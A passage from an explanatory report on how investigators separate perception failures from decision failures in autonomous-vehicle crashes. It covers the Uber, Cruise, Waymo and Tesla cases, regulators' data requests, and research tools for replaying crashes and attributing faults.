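| Emergency recognized | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Emergency braking | Not enabled | Withheld for one second, then allowed only if it could prevent the collision |
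| Alert to the operator | System not designed to give one | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |

The preliminary report mentioned that the software's predictions of Herzberg's path had varied. It did not explain that each new classification discarded her tracking history, or that the software had placed her outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Those details showed the earlier perception failure.

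The preliminary report also noted that the self-driving system was operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. This is compatible with the later findings, because the software was designed to discard the tracking history and suppress braking. A fault log can only show that a component has stopped working as intended, so it would not reveal that the intended behavior was dangerous.

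Other records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The camera facing her recorded her looking down from about six seconds to about one second before impact. Her failure was also one of perception, since she did not look at the road in time.

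Investigators had no comparable record for Herzberg. The NTSB could not determine whether she had made an error of perception, by failing to see the car or misjudging its speed, or an error of judgment, by assuming that it would brake.

### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's drug-impaired crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It did not mention the classifier, the prediction module or the braking rule in its probable-cause statement.

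In its report on the crash, the NTSB reasoned that an experimental system will have failures, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around it. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash.

The NTSB determines a probable cause in stages. Investigators first gather facts with help from "parties", organizations with relevant expertise, which in this case included Uber and Volvo. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can propose causes, but under the rules described in the NTSB's *The Party System*, they take no part in the analysis. Staff then piece together the sequence of events and draft a report with a probable cause, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. In major cases the Board's members vote on the draft and may change it, according to NTSB guidance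 (2024).

NTSB investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The historian of science Peter Galison traces investigators' duty to name a probable cause to the US Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 and notes that their conclusions were deliberately kept out of court. Federal law still bars the use of NTSB accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

An official cause therefore does not identify the module that failed. The counterfactual tests compare parts of the software, while the NTSB also considers the operator, the company and the regulators. A database that sorted incidents by probable cause would list the Tempe crash under human distraction, although the log records serious software failures. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that, at the meeting where the Board adopted the report, Chairman Robert Sumwalt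 called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's ineffective safety culture.

Other agencies use different categories. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) identifies "contributing factors", and its *Investigation report terminology* requires each one to pass a test for existence and a test for influence. Under that approach, the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history could be a contributing factor in its own right.

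### Uber's later software and the recommendations

Uber later ran the same event through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of about 88 meters. It predicted that she would cross the road and started braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

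The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and included jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Because Uber tested these and other changes together, the result does not show which mattered most. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash whose details its engineers already knew.

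This was a test of the repair rather than a strict replay, because the software had changed. It may also show that the original sensor data contained enough information to recognize Herzberg as a pedestrian, but that depends on what Uber fed into the software. The technical report describes a simulation of the crash's sensor data, while the final report describes one that included the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. If Uber reconstructed the scene from those positions, the simulated data may have been clearer than the original data.

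Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which is weak evidence about false alarms at the 72 km/h it had allowed in Tempe. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking on, returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that detects when the driver looks away from the road.

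The NTSB made six recommendations:

- The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration should require safety self-assessment reports from companies that test automated cars on public roads.
- It should also evaluate those reports and check that the plans include adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of operators.
- Arizona should require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
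- Arizona should set up a group of experts to review the applications.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt similar requirements.
- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

None of them calls for a change to classification, prediction or braking, which Uber had already revised. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that the company later promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars.

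## Cruise and Waymo: incidents where the two categories blur

The Tempe log showed a perception failure followed by a decision failure. Two later robotaxi incidents are harder to separate into those categories. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street after its software misidentified where the car had hit her. In Austin in 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, sent a request for help to a person, and drove past the bus after the person gave a wrong answer.

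### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A woman stepped into the crosswalk ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her. The Cruise car stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove about six meters (20 feet) with her trapped underneath.

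Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in one filing, with many of Exponent's technical passages blacked out. Exponent's engineers went through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, later merged the timelines from the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

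| Seconds from the car's first contact | Speed (km/h) | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | A pedestrian who would clear the lane in time |
| −4.8 | 24 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Paths for her and the Nissan that could collide |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | A pedestrian outside the car's path |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | A pedestrian, but only intermittently |
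| −0.25 | 31 | The car starts to brake and steer right | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | 30 | The front bumper hits her | A side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops on top of her | A place where it should not stay |
| 1.83 | Up to 12 | The car moves off | No person |
| 5.8 | – | Her body has made the wheels turn unevenly | A loss of driving capability |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good | No person |

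### How the software lost her

The software had tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car braked anyway, because the software detected something in the way.

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the car had been hit. It inferred the location from tracking data from just before the impact. By then the woman was so low and close that the lidar sensors used for this purpose detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact.

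Cruise's rules called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision of this kind, but for pulling over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and correctly followed the rule for one. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent identified the misclassified impact as the root cause of the drag and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

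The software needed the pedestrian's position and had it wrong. The missing "pedestrian" label mattered less because the post-collision rules treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person. An unidentified object therefore got the same response as a pedestrian.

The car made its final stop because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. If the software had not reacted to the wheel, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her up to 30 meters. An investigator with only a video might have taken the stop as evidence that the software had found her.

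Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the software and described a problem that could follow a collision with a pedestrian "low on the ground". Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise also said that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. The update changed the "collision detection subsystem", which both detected collisions and chose the response, so the component's name does not show whether Cruise improved the detection, the choice or both.

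### Is a mistake about the car's own collision a perception failure?

A hazard can be a fact about the car itself, in this case that a woman was underneath it. The software never formed a usable representation of that fact, so this was a perception failure by the definition used so far. The first counterfactual test gives the same result, because Cruise's own rules would have called for an emergency stop if the software had correctly recorded a frontal collision.

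The second test depends on what a competent planner would have done with the description the software had. That description included a collision with something that might be a person. The software had also tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a short distance away. Koopman argues that the car should therefore have stayed still until a remote operator had assessed the situation. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging her by then.

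| Standard of planning | Would the car act well on a correct description? | Would a competent planner act well on the car's description? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's own rules | Yes, by stopping and staying | No, because it would pull over | Perception failure |
| Koopman's standard | Yes, by stopping and staying | Yes, by waiting for a remote operator | Undetermined |

Koopman's standard leaves the case undetermined because a better detector or a more cautious rule would each have prevented the drag. Koopman also considers map errors inevitable and argues that a post-collision rule has to tolerate them.

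This standard seems better for a car that has just hit something it cannot identify. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver in that position needs to know only that the victim's position is unknown. The case against the planning rule is weaker, though, if the detector passed on only the words "side impact". The planner would then have received no information about how poor the evidence was, and the fault would lie in the design of the message between them.

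### The seconds before the impact

The two categories also blur earlier in the sequence. When the woman was in the Nissan's lane, the software had predicted paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would conflict with each other. Exponent could infer the coming collision from the logged paths, so the system had encoded this information but did not use it. That is a decision failure if the hazard is defined as the Nissan being about to hit her. But the system never represented that she was about to land in the Cruise car's lane, so defining the hazard that way makes it a perception failure.

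Whether the car could have avoided her is also in dispute. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had requested braking by the time she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. The software sent the command about half a second after she landed. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the deadline for braking.

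Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver probably could not have stopped in time, since people typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to an ordinary human. A robot that reacts no faster than a person lacks one of the main safety advantages its makers advertise.

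Koopman identifies an even earlier possible decision failure. The Cruise car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the woman was crossing its lane. The software had detected her and correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when the car arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react to what followed.

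### The Waymo car and the school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of the street. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

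The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. There was no crash.

The failure is spread over three parts of the system, and each needs different evidence.

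| Part | What the NTSB's account shows | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The car's description of the scene | The software asked about exactly the right hazard | The probability it gave to active signals, before and after the answer |
| The agent's answer | The answer was wrong | What the agent could see, and for how long |
| The rule for accepting the answer | The car drove on after one "No" | Whether the car's own sensors could overrule an agent |

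If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, which points to bad information. But the car had already stopped for the bus, and its sensors may still have been detecting the lights and stop arms when it drove on. If so, the software gave the agent's answer more weight than the sensor data, which would be a decision failure.

How much weight the answer deserved depends on how sure the software was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

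odds after "No" = odds before × P("No" if signals are active) / P("No" if they are not)

Suppose, for illustration, that agents wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the rest.

| Probability of active signals before the answer | Probability after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 28% |

If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the probability that passing is wrong is below about 1%. Even a fairly reliable "No" would not bring the probability that low in any of these cases, so the car should wait or ask again. If wrongly passing is only ten times as bad, the limit rises to about 9%, and the car should go in the first two cases. The calculation also assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the software's. If glare or a poor camera angle misled both of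 them, the agent's answer would be weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months by then. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, and Waymo filed a recall on December 10. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm.

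A car that stopped and then drove on must have detected something that made it stop. This suggests a decision failure, but a car that lost sight of the signals after stopping would behave the same way. The recall report also mentions features meant to keep Waymo cars from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule for keeping out of the way may have conflicted with the rule for staying stopped.

Waymo said it had updated all affected cars by November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. But Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School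 Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA said most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, but this does not show that the fix had no effect. The recalled software dated from August 20, 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, so it was in use for about three months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. At a constant rate, and ignoring school holidays and changes in the fleet, about 80% of incidents would have come after the fix. A proper comparison needs the number of incidents and the number of buses the cars encountered. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

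The result of a repair is also evidence about whether the diagnosis was right. If Waymo corrected the rule for staying stopped and its cars still passed buses, either the correction was incomplete or there was another cause, possibly the agent's wrong answer in January. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

### Who can read the logs

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor.

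A bystander's video might show when the child came into view, but only Waymo's logs record when the software detected the child. Public claims about the detection time therefore come from the company under investigation, at least until an agency publishes its own analysis of the data. Even if the software detected the child instantly, driving at that speed past double-parked cars outside a school may still have been a bad decision.

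Cruise's first account of its collision shows the risk of relying on a company's statements. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff drafted notes for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff did not yet know the car had then dragged her. By that morning more than 100 employees knew, but Cruise kept giving the media incomplete facts. It played or tried to play the full video for regulators without pointing out the dragging, and internet problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

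### Automated fault attribution

Researchers have tried to automate the search for a faulty module, so far mainly with simulated crashes. *ROCAS* replays a crash in a simulator and looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, such as removing a truck. It compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the first module whose output diverged. Finally, it searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the crash.

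The researchers tested this method on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, using two modular driving systems, Apollo and LAV. The method found a setting responsible for the accidents in ten types. The other two types resulted from missing features, such as a way to avoid collisions from the side or rear, so there was no wrong setting to find. A 12-hour search across all 1,114 of Apollo's settings, without first identifying a module, found nothing.

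One result in *ROCAS* shows why such labels need care. A LAV car braked suddenly in a roundabout because a red truck looked slightly like a red traffic light. The network's estimated probability that the car should brake rose to about 20%, above the 10% threshold for braking. *ROCAS* attributed the accident to perception, but prevented it by raising the threshold. For another type of accident, in which the car responded to the wrong traffic light, it raised the threshold from 10% to 90%. With that setting, a car could ignore a real red light even when the network estimated an 80% probability that it should brake.

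The changed settings did better than the originals on 200 slightly altered versions of the same runs. But these were small variations on a false alarm, so they are a poor test of whether the car still stops for real red lights. The researchers acknowledge that a person has to inspect each result, and that the method can help tune a setting but not fix the underlying problem.

*ACAV* works from recorded messages. It first discards the parts of a recording that have no bearing on the crash. In tests, this removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the critical ones. It then compares the car's plan with the paths other vehicles took, and checks first for prediction errors, then for planning errors, then for failure to follow the plan.

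In 110 simulated crashes, the tool identified at least one cause in 103. It reported a loss of control in all 103, because every crash took place in rain or snow, so that label did not help tell them apart. The researchers then planted faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 more crashes. Accuracy was 96.4% for faults in prediction and 85.7% for faults in planning. They planted none in object detection, and none of the tool's five labels covers an object the car failed to detect. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the tool could separate a missed pedestrian from a bad plan.

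*ACAV* also judges a forecast by what happened next, so a forecast can count as wrong even if nobody could reasonably have made a better one. In the Cruise collision, people disagreed about whether a better forecast was reasonable to expect. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to predict the woman's path after the Nissan hit her, while Koopman argues that the danger was apparent even if her exact path was not.

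Neither paper reports a test on a real crash. *ROCAS* explains that companies usually treat their accident data as proprietary. Both methods also rely on readable messages between modules. In an end-to-end system, *ROCAS* could identify the object that triggered a crash but not the part of the software responsible.

### What the logs leave to judgment

Cruise's logs showed when the software lost track of the woman, where it registered the impact and why the car moved again. Whether pulling over was a reasonable rule can't be determined from the logs, because it depends on how the danger of moving after a collision compares with the danger of standing in traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking streets may have influenced the design. Fleet records could show how often other vehicles hit stopped cars, but someone still has to decide how much risk to a trapped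 pedestrian is acceptable to clear the road.

In the Waymo case, investigators also have to decide what counts as part of the system. If the remote agent does, the system misread the bus, and the fix might be a clearer image or better training for agents. If only the car does, the agent gave it wrong information from outside the system, and the main question is whether the software should have relied on that information. Waymo is responsible for both the software and the remote assistance, so counting only the car would leave out part of what the company can fix.

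## What can be recovered from an end-to-end system after a crash

In the Uber and Cruise cases, investigators could read the messages that one software module had passed to another. An end-to-end driving network may have no such messages. After a crash, investigators are usually left with sensor recordings, the steering and braking commands, and sometimes side outputs. These are readable descriptions of the scene that the network produces alongside its plan, such as a list of detected objects or a map of occupied space.

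Sensor recordings can show whether the car's sensors picked up any sign of the hazard, and commands can show whether the car responded. Side outputs are harder to interpret.

### How Tesla and Waymo build their systems

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described the company's design as a single network that takes in camera images and other data and produces control commands. It can also produce readable outputs, including occupied space, other road users and traffic signals. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as trained end to end, but with structured outputs for objects, their attributes and the road layout. A separate layer in the car checks the paths the network generates.

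Both designs can therefore produce the kind of description an investigator wants, but the network may not produce it on every drive, and the car may not save it.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for crash records: video with and without annotations, logs from the network that links the car's computers, drawings of the planned path, and re-creations of what the car's screen would have displayed. A re-creation is good evidence only if it uses the same software and input as the car did.

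### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough.

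NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

That finding suggests a perception failure, but losing track of a vehicle differs from never detecting it. If FSD had detected a vehicle ahead and then lost it in the glare, a competent planner might have slowed down anyway, because the vehicle was probably still there. Koopman made a similar argument about the pedestrian Cruise's software lost track of.

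These crashes involve two hazards, the vehicle ahead and poor visibility. FSD could miss the vehicle and still prevent a crash by recognizing that its cameras were impaired and warning the driver in time. NHTSA asked Tesla how long each step takes.

| Interval | What a long delay would suggest |
|---|---|
| From when the fog, dust or glare comes into view to when FSD recognizes it | Perception failure |
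| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over control | Decision failure |
| From first detection to the alert | Decision failure, unless the early evidence was weak |

NHTSA also asked for the alert software's detection threshold and its counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Those counts would let investigators tell poor discrimination from a strict threshold. NHTSA also asked about changes since April 2023 that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they also reduced correct detections.

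Tesla estimated that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. This estimate is weaker evidence than a replay because it does not establish whether the car would have warned the driver early enough. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the agency believes there may be more such crashes.

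NHTSA upgraded its Tesla FSD crash probe to an engineering analysis in March 2026, the last investigative step before the agency makes its decision, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In July, the agency requested all materials related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", with answers due by August 12, 2026. If radar would have detected the vehicles ahead, at least some of these crashes involved a failure at the sensor stage.

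### Tesla cars at red lights

A second investigation concerns FSD cars that broke traffic laws. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Most reports involved cars entering intersections on a red light or moving into opposing lanes.

Some of the cars that crashed after entering an intersection on red appear to have stopped completely first. As with the Waymo cars and the school buses, this does not show whether perception or decision failed. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the placement of its signals or an error in the map may have contributed. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Knowing what it changed, such as the map or the planner, would help identify the cause.

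NHTSA came close to asking Tesla to separate perception from decision in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It had to include how FSD classified each signal, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and the car's planned actions.

| Classification of a red light | Planned response | Likely reading |
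|---|---|---|
| Green | Drive on | Perception failure, if the plan depended on this classification |
| Red | Drive on | Decision failure, or a classification that the planner did not use |
| Red | Stop, but the car drives on | Failure to carry out the plan, or the driver pressed the accelerator |
| Missing | Drive on | Undetermined |

NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what FSD indicates to the driver and what it plans to do. Some drivers had complained that the screen displayed the wrong signal. If the car could act on something different from what it displayed, the screen would be a poor guide to the cause of a crash.

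Collecting the data took months. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it had 8,313 records to review by hand at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026), which is about 28 days of work. In February, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to convert logs and videos into a readable format. In March, NHTSA granted a further extension, to April 17, for the crash timelines. Where the agreed data was not available, Tesla would supply a written narrative instead. Investigators have no independent way to check such a narrative, so it can help explain a log but cannot replace one.

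### What outsiders can learn

The public usually learns only whether the system was on, which doesn't show what the network detected. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash that killed a man on Route 55. Tesla's data listed driver assistance as engaged, but the public version contained redactions. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem with federal records.

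Control records can at least show whether the driver or the system was controlling the car. In another fatal crash, NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). If the driver's input caused a crash, the network's perception may have had little to do with it.

More detailed records often stay private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one Tesla response in the visibility case has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole response. Later that year, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covered marked information about 22 reported incidents. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs, but this secrecy leaves outsiders relying on the companies'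 own accounts, as in Waymo's Santa Monica crash.

Reports can also arrive late. One of the nine crashes in the visibility case, a fatal one, happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to its detection software the next day. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

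### Why a side output can mislead

A network may compute a shared internal representation of the scene, then use one branch to list objects for display on a screen and another to plan a path. The planning branch does not receive that list, so an engineer could delete a pedestrian from the list without changing the plan.

*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which information a planner depended on. The planner was part of DriveInsight, a network whose design is now old. It received an internal bird's-eye view computed from cameras and lidar, along with readable information that included a list of obstacles, the state of the traffic lights and the route. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and measured how well the car drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed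 by a score for avoiding infractions.

| Input removed | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% | 0.96 |
| List of obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% | 0.95 |
| Bird's-eye view | 51.66 | 80.82% | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% | 0.68 |
| Route | 20.64 | 29.03% | 0.64 |

Removing the obstacle list made almost no difference, probably because the bird's-eye view already contained the obstacles. When the researchers instead hid random parts of the bird's-eye view, the car became more likely to hit obstacles, even though it still had the readable information.

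Suppose a car with this design hits a pedestrian who appears correctly in the obstacle list but not in the bird's-eye view. By the definitions used so far, this would be a decision failure, because the system encoded the pedestrian and did not use the information. But the most effective repair might be to the part of the network that builds the bird's-eye view. Conversely, if the list omits a pedestrian whom the bird's-eye view contains, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the planner had no information about them.

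Some readable inputs did affect the plan. When Li and colleagues changed a green light to red in the planner's input, the car braked before the stop line. The plan also became more sensitive to the obstacle list when something appeared ahead, so an input with a small average effect can have a larger one in a particular scene.

The experiment has other limits. The simulator supplied the readable inputs, so they were more accurate than a network's own outputs would be. The researchers also hid inputs at random during training, which may have taught the network to work without them. An investigator would need to repeat the test on the network involved in the crash, using similar scenes.

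### Driving scores do not identify the cause

In the DriveInsight results, removing the bird's-eye view produced nearly the same driving score, route completion and infraction score as removing the traffic lights. Anyone who saw only those numbers could not tell which input was missing.

More recently, in *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end networks, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 simulated scenarios. Of these, 75 involved work zones, 10 involved jaywalking, and 15 involved people hidden by vehicles or buildings. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras.

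| Network | Score on the standard Bench2Drive test | Score on Safe2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| LEAD | 94.70 | 39.95 |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 41.00 |

LEAD and SimLingo scored almost equally on Safe2Drive, but their failures differed. LEAD collided on 70% of the jaywalking routes and SimLingo on 50%. On work-zone routes, LEAD collided on 36% and SimLingo on 45%.

Differences in collision rates across weather conditions give some indication of the cause. SimLingo's rate of collisions with fixed parts of the scene rose from 18% on clear days to 48% on stormy nights, while LEAD's fell from 26% to 21%. Sahu and colleagues suggest that poor visibility affects camera-only networks more. That would be a perception problem, but a pattern across many routes does not establish what happened on any one of them.

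In one stormy-night scenario, a child ran into the road. People checking the video judged that the child became visible 1.2 seconds before LEAD's collision and 0.65 seconds before SimLingo's. Neither system braked steadily. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h, while SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h.

The video shows that a person could have seen the child, but not that either network encoded the child. SimLingo also had very little time to react. If it was already traveling at its impact speed, it covered about 6.5 meters after the child appeared, and it needed about 5.5 meters to stop when braking at 9 m/s². It would have had to brake fully within about a tenth of a second. Its high speed in a storm may therefore have been the more important error.

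Sahu and colleagues also infer a weakness in decision-making from red-light violations. All three of LEAD's violations and four of SimLingo's six happened on clear days, when the signals should have been easy to see. But a network can still encode a clearly visible red light as green, or as a signal for another lane.

One version of the score adds a penalty when a car hits something without slowing down first, which distinguishes a late reaction from none. But a car that never detected the child would receive the same penalty as one that detected the child and didn't slow down.

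### What a faithful replay needs

A replay can recover much of what the car did not save, because investigators can record the network's activations, read its side outputs and test which information affected the plan. For this to work, they need:

- **The exact network and software.** A later version may fix the fault or have different ones. The software that prepares images and turns plans into commands must match too.
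- **The full sensor input.** This includes every camera, any lidar or radar, the car's speed, the map and the route.
- **The preceding seconds.** Many networks combine new images with stored information from earlier ones. DriveInsight, for example, keeps a memory of recent frames. A replay that starts too late will begin with the wrong memory.
- **Any random choices.** If the network samples its plans, investigators need the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.
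- **The computer's behavior.** Different chips can round numbers differently, and an overloaded computer may drop an image or finish a calculation late.

Without the seed, investigators can still estimate a failure rate from repeated runs. Small rounding differences usually matter only in borderline cases, but a crash may be one of those.

A good way to check a replay is to compare its commands with those the car recorded. If the steering and braking match closely up to the crash, the replay is probably faithful. If the replay brakes earlier, the recording is not a valid input after that point, because a slower car would have had a different view. Investigators would then need a simulator to test whether the earlier braking would have prevented the crash.

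Much of this is lost if only a video clip and the car's speed survive. In the invented crash with the crouching man, investigators could still run the network on the clip, but the result would be hard to interpret. The network might detect him only because the clip differs from the original input, or miss him only because compression removed detail that the original contained.

Glare makes this problem worse. Tesla has said that its "direct photon-counting" technique, which uses the camera sensor's light measurements, prevents glare from reducing performance. If so, a saved video could look washed out even though the network had a usable signal.

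Saving everything takes a lot of storage. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 five-megapixel images a second at 12 bits per pixel. Thirty seconds of uncompressed images would take up about 54 gigabytes. A car could continually overwrite a recording of that length and keep it only after a crash, but it would lose the recording of any incident it did not detect.

### What recorders have to keep

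Existing rules require recorders to store little of what a replay needs. US rules do not require cars to have event data recorders, but they specify what a recorder must store if a car has one. The long-standing version covers speed, throttle and brake use for the five seconds before a crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule to extend this to 20 seconds and ten samples a second. For the three seconds before the invented crash, that would give about 30 speed readings instead of six. But neither version requires camera footage, and the brake entry records whether someone pressed the pedal, so it may not show braking by the software.

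UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate data storage system that records events such as switching the lane-keeping system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency maneuver. The storage system also makes the software version identifiable. These records mainly show whether the driver or the lane-keeping system was in control, not what the lane-keeping system detected.

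| Information | US event data recorder | UN Regulation No. 157 storage | NHTSA's requests to Tesla |
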